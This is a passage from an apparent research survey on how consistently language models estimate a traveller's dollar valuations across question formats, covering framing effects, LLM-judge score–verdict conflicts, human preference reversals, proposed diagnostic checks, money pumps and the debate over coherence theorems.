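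Switching from Hong Kong to US dollars changed only a few values much, and raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made little difference. The amount of text about a feature mattered more. Removing the explanation that the club serves breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant cut the value of club access by about half for all three models. A longer description of the harbour view, mentioning sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues treat these as framing effects and warn that hotels could exploit them. But a traveller who learns that breakfast is included has a reason to pay more, so some of the change may be a sensible response to new information.

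Kireyev's prompt variants separate the two possibilities better, because two of them leave the information unchanged. One presents each hotel as a record in JSON, a structured data format, and the other moves the price to the top of the list. Another variant says that the booking is for a value-conscious client, and the last lets the model reason before it answers. The table gives the value of one review point for a $250 room under each:

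| Model | Original | JSON | Price first | Client described | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | none | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

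Phi-4 Mini has no value under JSON because it stopped responding to price. In the other cases, the two layout changes shifted the amounts by −39% to +59%. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, particularly for Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3 4B. Gemma2 9B's drop from $70 to $43 is too large for that explanation, since the standard errors are $8 and $6. The client and the reasoning had larger effects than the layout. Every model put a higher price on quality when told that the client was value-conscious, which is odd unless "value" suggested quality for money more than thrift.

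Even changes that no reader would notice can affect a model's choices. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, studies language models that stand in for customers in market research. (The working paper dates from March 2024, but the current version tests much newer models.) One question offers a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. When he inserted four invisible characters after the question, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Inserting five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Repeating one version of the question would not have revealed either effect.

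Mohammadi picked these two cases to make the point, so they don't show how large such effects usually are. The cheaper flight was also Option A in both, so the blank lines may have moved the model away from the letter A rather than from the cheaper flight. Still, the second shift is large. It lowers the log-odds by 2, which would change the inferred value of the shorter trip by $60 in the invented example of the eight-hour and five-hour flights.

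He then measured how much of an answer depends on the products. Starting from a prompt in which a placeholder replaces every word, he added the words back in many different orders and averaged the change in log-odds that each word produced, which is called its Shapley value. Across 16 versions of the flight question, the prices and travel times together accounted for a median of 8.6% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answers, and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B, the highest of the four models he tested. The rest went to the labels, the connecting words and the instruction, without which the question can't be answered. The percentages for prices and travel times depend on how he set up the calculation, and they rise when he groups words together, so they don't measure how much price matters to a model.

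Mohammadi's test of the word "only" is easier to interpret, because writing "costs only $200" should make the cheaper flight more attractive. He added the word to 1,024 versions of the question that differed in small details of presentation. Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose in 347 versions, fell in 429 and stayed the same in 248, so a test of a single version could have shown any of the three results.

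A mismatch between amounts inferred from choices and amounts stated directly would therefore be hard to interpret if the choices used only one layout, because the layout alone might account for a gap of 30% or 40%. It would be better to estimate the value from choices under several layouts and both orders, then check whether the stated amount falls within that range. None of these studies did so, because none collected stated amounts. Alexander and Kling's river survey comes closer because it included both votes and maximum payments.

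### Scores have no exchange rate

A point out of 10 has no fixed dollar value, so a researcher has to assume one to check scores against an offer-pair answer. For example, if the five-hour flight scores 8, the eight-hour flight scores 7, and the offer-pair answer puts the five-hour flight $30 ahead, the scores match that answer only if a point is worth $30.

The simplest assumption is that one point is worth $30 throughout the scale, and the researcher can test it on a third flight. If that flight scores 5, the eight-hour flight should be worth $60 more. But if the model's answer is $100, the mismatch might come from the assumption. The step from 5 to 6 could be bigger than the step from 7 to 8, just as moving from a failing grade to a pass matters more than moving between two good grades. The question "How good is this flight, from 1 to 10?" allows any rule that gives better flights higher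 scores. With only the scores and the direct comparison, the one clear contradiction is a higher score for the flight that loses the comparison.

If the score covers only the flight, a program can't account for the fare afterward, because it can't subtract dollars from points. The prompt therefore has to show the price and ask for a score of the whole offer.

Rounding can also make scores and choices differ. Two flights can both round to a 7 even though one is slightly better, so a model may give them equal scores but pick the better one in a direct comparison. One utility function can produce both answers. Researchers have to decide whether to count this as a conflict, and their decision has a large effect on the results.

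### Conflicts between scores and verdicts

Developers often have one language model judge another's answers, either by scoring each answer or by choosing the better of two. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) checked whether the two methods agree. They collected answers from a range of models to 580 questions from two public chatbot tests, and built 10,800 pairs of answers with scores from 1 to 5. The judge gives its own opinion of the text, so the task is much closer to marking essays than to estimating what a traveller would pay.

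A pair of answers counts as a conflict if the answer that wins the direct comparison has the lower score, if one answer wins despite equal scores, or if the comparison is a tie despite unequal scores. By this count, Llama 3.1 70B had conflicts in 23.3% of pairs, GPT-4o in 28.0% and Llama 3.2 3B in 36.7%.

Those rates are an upper limit on how often a judge reversed itself. A five-point scale produces many equal scores. Ties are also common in the direct comparisons, because Wang and colleagues asked for each verdict twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. A judge strongly biased toward the first answer would therefore produce mostly ties, and each would count as a conflict unless the scores were also equal.

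Wang and colleagues remedy this by using the judge model's probabilities for all the possible scores, which the ordinary method discards. Say that one answer gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while another gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. They also ask the model for a score out of 100 to allow finer distinctions, then convert the expected score back to the original range.

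They treat verdicts in a similar way. Suppose that in one order the judge gives answer X a probability of 0.6, answer Y 0.3 and a tie 0.1, and that in the other order the figures are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. The two most likely verdicts differ, so the ordinary method records a tie. Adding the probabilities gives X 0.95, Y 0.75 and a tie 0.3, so X wins. The table shows the conflict rate with the ordinary scores and with the expected scores. It also shows how often a set of four answers contained a violation of transitivity, such as a circle of preferences or a chain of ties that ends in a win:

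| Judge | Conflicts, ordinary | Conflicts, remedy | Transitivity violations, ordinary | Transitivity violations, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

The remedy reduced violations of transitivity by roughly three quarters or more. Wang and colleagues trace most of these violations to ties, which the remedy breaks. It reduced conflicts between scores and verdicts by only a fifth to a third, so coarse scores caused a smaller share of those conflicts. Scores and verdicts still disagreed in 15% to 29% of pairs.

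The remedy also raised agreement with human-checked reference verdicts, from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest judge. Part of this gain could come simply from breaking ties. A tie counts as wrong whenever the reference verdict has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would sometimes help.

A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had conflicts in 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. This goes against the idea that reasoning makes a judge more coherent. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics had weakened the model's ability to judge, but this is a guess based on a comparison of only two small models.

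Taking an expected score, as TrustJudge does, achieves in one call roughly what averaging many repeated answers does. Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each question in dollars, with no five-step scale to lose information, and still found mismatches across formats. Those mismatches must have a source other than the coarse scores and lost probabilities that TrustJudge corrects.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each question far more often, but on a much smaller set. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of good answers. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer from 1 to 10, also 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's majority verdict on that pair. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges usually named a winner.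 Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into a verdict.

That may be right for the pairs where the verdict kept changing, but it doesn't follow from the small gaps in score. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a better answer had little room to score higher, and no one knows how strong a preference 0.36 points represents. A steady verdict is consistent with a small gap in the same direction. His advice on repetition holds either way, because it took 11 verdicts, on average, for the majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

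### Comparing formats on models' own preferences

A few researchers have compared question formats when asking a model about its own preferences. Their results are evidence about whether different questions measure the same thing, but they don't directly test how well a model estimates a traveller's valuations.

Ren and colleagues (2026) compared self-reports with pairwise comparisons in 42 models and found a mean correlation of 0.47. The two kinds of answer are clearly related, but a correlation of that size means one accounts for only about 22% of the variance in the other. Noise could explain part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. If each format correlated at only 0.7 with a repeat of itself, two formats that measured the same preference would also correlate at about 0.7. A correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the units, so even a perfect one wouldn't show that the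 amounts match.

Hung (2026) used five instruments, or ways of eliciting a preference, on the same 15 outcomes. Of the variance that was specific to a model, 87.6% was tied to the instrument, so the differences between models under one instrument mostly did not appear under another. Taken at face value, this is a more serious problem than Ren and colleagues' correlation, because a researcher who ranked models by how much they value some outcome would get a different ranking from each instrument. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single author's report on a short research sprint and covers only five models, after Hung excluded three of the original eight. With so few models, one unusual model could change the percentage considerably.

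## Finding out why the answers disagree

A residual of $50 between two flights could have several causes, which need different remedies. Asking in both orders will remove a bias towards whichever offer comes second, but it won't help if the model's item answers are guesses at the usual fare. Ford and colleagues measured how much the formats disagree but did not identify the source. A researcher can separate the causes by changing the prices, the order or the description, because each cause produces a different pattern of answers. Most of the candidate causes come from research on people, whose answers also depend on the form of the question.

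### Preference reversals in people

Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference. Its best-known failure involves bets. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another gives a 10% chance of $90. Many people choose the first, yet put a higher price on the second when pricing each bet alone. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain them away, but the reversals persisted in their own experiments. According to a review by Cailloux and Destercke (2017), *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, researchers agree that reversals happen but still debate the cause.

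Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) added a third question to find out whether the choices or the prices were causing the reversals. People chose between the two bets, priced them, and also chose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Someone who prices the long shot at $12 but would rather have $8 in cash has overpriced it. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for about two thirds of the reversals, and circular preferences for only about a tenth. They argued that people give the prize more weight when pricing a bet than when choosing between bets, because the prize and the price are both in dollars.

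A similar third question could help locate a model's error. If the item answer for flight x is $300, a researcher can ask in separate calls whether the traveller would buy it at $270. Mostly negative answers would suggest that $300 is too high. This proposed check works only if the yes-or-no answers are less biased than the prices.

People can also weigh an attribute differently when choosing than when matching, a task in which they fill in the number that makes two options equally good. Cailloux and Destercke describe a 1988 study by Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people did the matching task, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. The psychologists had predicted this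 because they expected the more prominent attribute, here pollution, to count for more in choosing than in matching.

An offer-pair query is a matching question, so the beach study is mainly relevant to conflicts between dollar amounts and binary choices. The conflict between votes and maximum payments in Alexander and Kling's river survey fits the same pattern, but a habit of voting yes could also produce that conflict.

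Item queries and offer-pair queries both ask for dollars, but the model sees one item in the first and two in the second. Hsee (1996) tested the effect of this difference by asking people to price second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered $19 and $27. People can tell that a torn cover is bad without a comparison, but few know how many entries a music dictionary should have until they see another one. The average offer for the larger dictionary was $4 lower than for the smaller one when people saw them separately and $8 higher when they saw them together, a cross-format residual of $12.

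### Stable preferences with noisy answers

Random error alone may explain some apparent reversals. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue and colleagues work out what choices and valuations to expect from stable preferences when both are noisy. Suppose that a shorter flight costs $80 more than a longer one and is worth $110 more to a traveller in both tasks. If random errors have a standard deviation of $60 in the traveller's choices and $20 in their valuations, they will choose the shorter flight 69% of the time but value it at over $80 more than the longer one 93% of the time.

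For one person whose errors are equally likely to go either way, the two percentages must at least fall on the same side of 50%. A group's percentages can fall on opposite sides even when every member meets this condition. Suppose six travellers in ten prefer the shorter flight. They choose it 55% of the time, and 95% of their valuations favour it. The other four prefer the longer flight. They choose the shorter one only 5% of the time, but their valuations are noisy and favour it 45% of the time. Overall, 35% of choices and 75% of valuations favour the shorter flight, although nobody's preference changed between tasks.

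O'Donoghue and colleagues then re-examined 323 experiments, nearly all from the literature on preference reversals. In 72% of them, more people chose the safer option than the valuations implied. The traditional test, under which stable preferences should produce equal shares in both tasks, rejects stability in 67% of the experiments. Their own test allows for different amounts of noise in the two tasks and rejects stability in 20%. It assumes that noise and preferences are each symmetric around their averages, and that noise is unrelated to preference. In another 424 experiments, where the same people gave both kinds of answer, the traditional test rejects stability in 55% and theirs in 12%. When they assume only that noise is symmetric, they reject stability in 3% of the first set and none of the second.

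These low rates are weak evidence that preferences are stable, because even under the strictest of these assumptions, stable preferences can produce half of all possible combinations of the two shares. The 424 experiments allow a stronger test, since they link each person's choices to that person's valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the experiments into 84 groups, averaging 815 people each, and estimated the average value implied by choices and the average implied by valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of groups under one estimation method and 82% under another.

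Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the rest. When people compared a sure amount with a lottery, their choices tended to be more cautious than their valuations if the lottery had two possible outcomes, and less cautious if it had three. The stronger test assumes normal distributions, but the stated valuations were somewhat skewed, which may explain some of the rejections.

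### How far this applies to a model

Most of this problem does not arise in Ford and colleagues' test. They compare average amounts instead of shares, and errors that average zero, however large, do not change an average in the long run. All the answers to a question come from one model reading one description, so the averages do not mix people with different preferences. The test's intervals and bootstrap already allow for the remaining random error.

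Unequal noise is a bigger problem for binary choices. If a researcher compares how often a model picks the shorter flight with how often its dollar answers favour that flight, the two rates could differ only because one format is noisier, and the researcher could mistake this for an inconsistency. A better test compares the price at which the choices split evenly with the average dollar answer. If the errors are symmetric, both should equal the underlying value, even when one format is much noisier.

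Models also allow a stricter test than most experiments on people, because one model can answer the same question many times. The condition for a single person then applies, so the two percentages must be on the same side of 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes and stated maximums in the river survey appear to fail this condition, so symmetric noise around one stable value is unlikely to explain why they conflict.

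Averaging also doesn't remove noise that shifts the average. For example, a model's errors might be percentages of the value instead of fixed amounts. If the logarithm of its answers has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is about 4.6% above the median. Flights with median valuations of $300 and $400 would then average $314 and $418, which widens the gap between them by less than $5. Skew of this size is therefore unlikely to cause a $50 residual. Comparing each question's average with its median would show how much skew there is.

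A larger bias could come from the difficulty of comparing an item with money. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that a comparison is easier when the overall difference in value is large relative to the sum of the differences on each attribute. In the example above, the shorter flight gains $110 on time and loses $80 on price, so the ratio is 30/190, or about 0.16. Comparing the same flight at two different fares gives a ratio of 1, the maximum, because there is no trade-off.

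Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts that difficulty causes errors in a choice between two options without favouring the worse option. In their model of pricing, however, a person goes down a list of cash amounts and decides at each one whether to take the cash or the bet. Someone with no idea how the bet compares with cash would, on average, switch in the middle of the list, so hard comparisons pull prices towards the centre.

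This can produce the classic reversal even when preferences are stable. A bet with a 90% chance of winning resembles a sum of cash, so people price it fairly accurately. The long shot is harder to compare with cash, and people's prices for it move up towards the middle of the list. Shubatt and Yang tested this explanation by changing the unit of the answer. When people stated a lottery's value as a probability of winning instead of a sum of cash, the overall reversals disappeared. The same happened with delayed payments when people answered in time instead of money.

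An item query contains no list of prices, so it isn't clear what central price a model's answers would drift towards, though it could be a typical fare. If they do drift, the model's prices should be too close together, especially for the items that are hardest to compare with money. A proposed check is to ask both kinds of question in hours of travel time instead of dollars and see whether the answers then favour the same flight.

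### Changing the listed prices

In the two-flight example, the direct answer implies that y is worth $150 more than x before the fares are subtracted. Under the quasi-linear rule, this implied difference must stay at $150 whatever the fares are. A researcher can test this by keeping both flights the same, changing their fares and asking again in new calls.

Raising both fares by the same amount tests the premise that a dollar counts equally at every price. The earlier traveller with $1,000, whose preferences violate it, gives a direct answer of −$29 at the original fares. When both fares are $100 higher, the answer falls to −$43 because each remaining dollar matters more to them. A traveller with quasi-linear preferences would give the same answer both times.

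If that test fails, the researcher can add to the description that the traveller has $10,000 to spend, which should nearly eliminate a residual caused by tight finances. If the cause is instead a firm spending limit, the item answers for several good flights would all bunch at the limit, even when direct comparisons show clear differences between them. These checks are proposals for dollar answers. The closest evidence from models is Kireyev's comparison of straight and curved price terms for hotel choices, where the models split about equally between the two.

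Raising only one of the fares tests for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. Suppose that the model moves its value for each item a fraction λ of the way towards the listed price. Its value for x becomes (1 − λ)U(x) + λp, and the direct answer becomes

r = (1 − λ){[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]}

The item query shows no price, so its answer stays the same. Anchoring of this kind shrinks the direct answer towards zero but never changes its sign. With λ at 0.25, a consistent answer of −$40 becomes −$30. Anchoring could therefore cause many of the mismatches in the audit, but it can't produce the +$10 in the example. It also can't explain the supported reversals, unless it affects one offer more than the other.

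If y's fare rises by $100 and x's stays the same, the price-adjusted answer should not change, but anchoring with λ = 0.25 raises it by $25. Under anchoring, raising both fares by $100 leaves the answer unchanged, which distinguishes anchoring from a shortage of money.

A model that takes a high price as a sign of quality would give the same numbers as one that anchors on the price. To tell the two apart, a researcher could state in the prompt that a computer assigned the prices at random. The price then carries no information about quality, so any effect that remains is more likely to be anchoring.

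Someone could test for anchoring with Ford and colleagues' existing hotel answers, because each room appears at three prices. If λ is 0.25, a model comparing the same room at $550 and $100 would answer about −$338 instead of the correct −$450. Pairs of different rooms are a better test, because a model may get the same-room comparison right by subtracting the prices and still anchor when the rooms differ.

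### Stretched scales and shifting weights

With many pairs, a researcher can look for several causes at once by fitting a line to the direct answers:

r = a + b × (difference in item answers) − c × (difference in listed prices)

A consistent model has a at zero and both b and c at one. The table shows what happens when only one cause is present and the researcher has assigned listed prices to items at random:

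| Cause | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item answers stretched by a factor k | 0 | 1/k | 1 |
| Direct answers anchored on listed prices | 0 | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Listed prices weigh too much in comparisons | 0 | 1 | above 1 |
| Fixed bonus for the second offer | the bonus | 1 | 1 |
| Random error in the item averages | 0 | below 1 | 1 |

A simpler check is to plot the price-adjusted direct answers against the differences in item answers. A slope other than one suggests that answers in the two formats are on different scales. If k is 1.5, the slope is about 0.67. But anchoring also lowers this slope, so it is better to estimate the effect of the listed prices separately.

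Random error can also look like a stretched scale. Suppose the true differences in value between flights have a standard deviation of $50, and each item average comes from 15 answers with a standard deviation of $30. A perfectly consistent model would have a slope of about 0.95. If the answers had a standard deviation of $150, the slope would drop to about 0.45. The researcher therefore needs to correct for the noise in the item averages before interpreting the slope. For a model as noisy as Qwen, this correction could change the slope more than any real stretching does.

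Stretching changes every attribute by the same factor. But if some attributes count more in comparisons than in pricing, as in Hsee's experiment, the factor depends on which attribute differs. Suppose 200 extra square feet add $200 a month to a model's item answer for an apartment but $300 in a direct comparison, while a shorter commute adds $100 in both. Then no single k fits both results. Pairs that differ in only one attribute would reveal this, and giving both apartments the same rent would keep price from affecting the comparison.

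Hsee's explanation suggests adding to the item query that apartments in the area range from 380 to 1,050 square feet, to give the model a range to judge the size against. If the residual shrinks, the answers probably disagreed because size is hard to value alone. The regression and both attribute checks are proposals for these two formats.

### Swapping the offers

Swapping the order of the options should only reverse the sign of the direct answer. Researchers have often run this check on models' choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) asked models binary questions twice, with the options in opposite orders. A model whose choice depended on the order failed the completeness requirement that an agent can compare any two options. Reasoning models did better than others on the set of tests that included this one. But the questions asked for a choice, so the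 results don't show how large an order effect would be in dollars.

Ford and colleagues' longer paths give some indirect evidence about dollar answers. A fixed bonus for the second offer adds up with every step, so it should cause a path residual 15 times as large with 16 steps as with two. For five of the six models, the average residual was at most 4.5 times as large, so a fixed bonus can't account for most of the residual at both lengths. Llama is the exception, but its two-step residual was too close to zero for the ratio to mean much. The bonus could still depend on the size of the difference, and swapping the offers would be a more direct test.

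### Market prices instead of the traveller's values

A model may answer an item query with the usual price of such a flight instead of the most this traveller would pay. The web probably contains far more fares than statements of people's maximums, so the usual price may be easier to produce. Such answers would barely change from one traveller to another. If the listed fares were close to the usual ones, subtracting them from the answers would leave almost nothing. The item answers would then imply that all the offers were about equally good, while in direct comparisons the model still chose the flight that suited the traveller.

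One check is to ask for the usual fare in separate calls and see whether the item answers follow it more closely than they follow the description. A stronger check is to change facts that affect only the usual fare or only the flight's value to the traveller. If the traveller will miss a wedding unless they arrive by noon, a suitable flight is worth more to them, but its usual fare stays the same. If fares on the route fell by a third last month, the usual fare is lower, but the trip is worth as much as before. An item answer that changes with the fall in fares but not with the wedding is probably a market price.

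The prompt has to state that no other flight is available. Otherwise, if fares fell generally, a sensible traveller would pay less for this flight because they could book another more cheaply. Both versions of the check are proposals.

### Buying and selling prices

Researchers use an item query to ask for a buying price, but they can also ask for the lowest price the traveller would accept for a ticket they already hold. Under the quasi-linear rule, the traveller is indifferent between keeping the ticket and selling it when the sale price equals U(x), so the lowest selling price should be the same as the buying price.

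People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. A shortage of money also makes the selling price higher than the buying price. The traveller with $1,000 who would pay at most $300 for a flight would want about $429 to give it up.

Tak and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-4B, a small model run with reasoning switched on. Its average selling price for the same objects was lower than its average buying price. Other reasoning models showed similar trends, and the selling price remained lower overall when Tak and colleagues framed the task differently. Neither the endowment effect nor a shortage of money can explain this.

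Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them name fair prices instead of pursuing their own interests. This is only a partial explanation, because a model that named the same fair price as buyer and seller would show no gap. To produce a reversed gap, it would have to favor the other party, offering more as a buyer than it asks as a seller.

Their questions were about the model's own buying and selling, so they do not show whether the same thing happens when a model answers for a described traveller. A proposed test is to ask for that traveller's selling price, which could reveal an error that the cross-format test misses, such as an extra $20 added to every buying price.

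## What a mismatch shows about a model's preferences

The audit found that no single utility function reproduces the models' answers. It is a short step from there to the claim that the models have no stable preferences, but that step needs premises the audit doesn't supply:

- The answers concern the model's own preferences.
- Both question formats report those preferences without bias.
- Anyone with stable preferences has one exact price for every exchange, with no range of prices they would accept.
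- A dollar counts the same at every price, as the quasi-linear rule assumes.

The premise about the dollar matters least for a cheap flight, because wealth effects on a $300 purchase are small for most travellers. If any of the other three premises is false, the mismatch has a different explanation. Ford and colleagues conclude only that one utility function can't accurately summarise the judgements.

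### An estimate for someone else

In the audit, the models were estimating a described user's preferences, so contradictions in their answers don't reveal the models' own preferences, just as an estate agent's contradictory appraisals don't reveal the agent's own taste in houses.

Passing the tests would show just as little about whether a model wants anything. A spreadsheet that stores one dollar value for each flight and subtracts the fare would pass every test, and we wouldn't say that it wants anything.

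A nonzero residual shows that the model either had no single estimate of what each flight is worth to the traveller or did not report that estimate accurately in both formats. Ford and colleagues' cross-format test follows from treating both kinds of answer as estimates of one utility function, as a program does when it combines them. They stress that the test "is not an assumption that humans answer differently framed questions identically".

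The other readings of a mismatch apply both to a model's estimate for a traveller and to any preferences of its own.

### One biased format

A model's direct comparisons and separate valuations could disagree even if the same stable values lie behind both, because one format may distort those values in a regular way, as a kitchen scale might always read a third too low. The checks in the last section test for particular distortions. To show that stable values remain after removing a distortion, a researcher has to predict new answers.

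In the two-flight example, the item answers are $300 for x and $400 for y, but the direct answer implies that y is worth $150 more. If item answers are always two thirds of what they should be, the corrected values are $450 and $600, and their difference matches the direct answer. This correction can be tested on a third flight. If its item answer is $500, its corrected value is $750, and a direct comparison should put it $150 above y before subtracting fares.

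If predictions like this hold for flights that the researcher didn't use to estimate the correction, it is reasonable to say that the model has one set of values and that item queries measure them badly. If every pair of flights needs its own correction, that claim can't be tested, because separate corrections can reconcile any answers. Ford and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results don't show how much of the mismatch a simple correction would remove.

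### Preferences that the question creates

Perhaps the model forms a value for a flight only when it answers a question, and different questions produce different values. Psychologists have proposed the same about people. Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an intuitive attraction that lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. By that definition, someone whose choice depends on how the researcher asks has no preference between the two options.

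They distinguish this from random variation. If a person sometimes picks x and sometimes y for no apparent reason, a researcher can still assume one underlying preference with some noise. That assumption doesn't work when the answer changes predictably with the form of the question.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, report such changes in language models. They asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed specific scenarios that required a choice. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

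However, some of their scenarios change more than the wording. In one, a car can spare five pedestrians only by hitting two other people. Someone could accept one death to save five but refuse to accept two, without changing their principles. The percentages therefore overstate how much the answers depend on the question alone.

Supported reversals were far rarer than mismatches in the audit, which suggests that amounts depend on the question more than rankings do. A model could have a fairly stable view of which flight suits the traveller better, but no stable view of how much better it is in dollars.

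### A range of acceptable prices

The description of the traveller doesn't include the value of an hour, and many real travellers couldn't give one. Suppose the traveller would clearly choose y if it cost less than $100 extra, and x if y cost more than $150 extra. Between those amounts, they have no preference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a preferential gap, and preferences that contain one are incomplete.

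A gap differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent values both options exactly equally, so any small improvement to one would settle it. Thornley's example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't decide between them may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with an extra dollar. At the listed fares, y costs $140 more than x, so our traveller is undecided, and they would still be undecided if y were $5 cheaper.

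Several utility functions together can represent such a traveller. One might value the flights at $300 and $400, and another at $300 and $450. The traveller prefers one offer to another only if every function ranks it higher. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods of this kind for advising people whose preferences are only partly known to the adviser.

Both of the audit's question formats require a single amount, so the model has to pick a point in the range. If its item answers come from the low end and its direct answer from the high end, the residual is $50. The traveller's preferences are stable because the range never changed. The contradiction comes from requiring a single amount when those preferences only specify a range.

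Being undecided over a range of price differences can't explain every mismatch. When the same hotel room is offered at two prices, the only correct answer is the price difference. A wide enough range would also fit almost any answers, so this explanation needs independent evidence. A researcher could ask in separate calls for the smallest and largest fare differences at which the traveller would be undecided, then check whether the differences implied by the two formats fall between them. Nobody seems to have tried this on the audit's questions yet.

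Binary choices make it hard to tell a gap from indifference. As Thornley points out, someone who has to choose will choose, perhaps arbitrarily, so an even split between two flights is consistent with either. Cailloux and Destercke mention experiments that let human participants state that two options are incomparable. They also cite a proposal to treat willingness to pay a small sum to postpone a decision as a sign of incomparability.

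### Losing $50 a cycle

Contradictory amounts can cost money if someone trades on them. Suppose that a program buys and sells tickets for the traveller at the amounts the model states, and that it starts with a ticket for flight x:

1. The direct answer implies that y is worth $150 more than x, so the program pays $150 to swap x for y.
2. The item answer for y is $400, so it sells y for $400.
3. The item answer for x is $300, so it buys x back for $300.

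The model now has the same ticket as before and $50 less. A series of trades like this is called a money pump because a trader can repeat it.

The loss is exactly the cross-format residual. If v(x) and v(y) are the item answers, p and q the fares and r the direct answer, one cycle costs

(r + q − p) − [v(y) − v(x)]

which is (10 + 360 − 220) − (400 − 300), or $50. If the residual is negative, the trader makes money by running the cycle in the opposite direction. At these exact prices, the program neither gains nor loses by its own valuation on any single trade. A trader who wanted to be sure of its agreement could improve each price by a dollar and still make $47.

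The cycle works only if the program will sell a ticket at the highest price the traveller would pay for it. If the program refused to sell y for less than $450, it would lose nothing. A person who gave these three answers might also lose nothing, because people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it (the endowment effect).

The program also has to act on the stated amounts. A model might answer $150 to a hypothetical question and still advise against the swap when someone offers it. The cycle of trades also repeats only if nothing in the system detects the pattern. The model in the audit couldn't detect it because each call was separate, but a program that kept a record of its trades could stop after one cycle.

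The pump shows that the amounts contradict one another, but it is an odd argument that a model has no stable preferences. A trader can count on $50 a cycle only because the average answers stay the same from one cycle to the next. If the answers drifted unpredictably, the trader would sometimes lose money.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will act. They argue that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and that advanced agents will act this way because they will avoid exploitation. If this is right, cross-format residuals may be a temporary defect that sufficiently capable systems will lose.

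People who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four conditions, including completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. That theorem is not about exploitation. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

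A money pump can exploit incomplete preferences. The traveller who is undecided whenever y costs $100 to $150 more than x might pay $120 to swap x for y, since they don't prefer to keep x at that price. They might then swap y back for x and $110, since they have no preference against that either. They would end up with their original flight and $10 less.

Thornley replies that their preferences don't force them to make both trades. They can follow a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Once they have traded x with all their money for y, they refuse to trade y for x with $10 less. He proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

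The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each condition of expected utility theory with a money pump, rejects policies of this kind. He argues that the agent has no reason to refuse the second trade, because the better option is no longer available and x with $10 less is not dominated by any option that still is. This argument relies on a principle he defends in the book, that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. But Thornley's claim is about how artificial agents will behave, and a designer could build an agent that follows Thornley's policy even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires.

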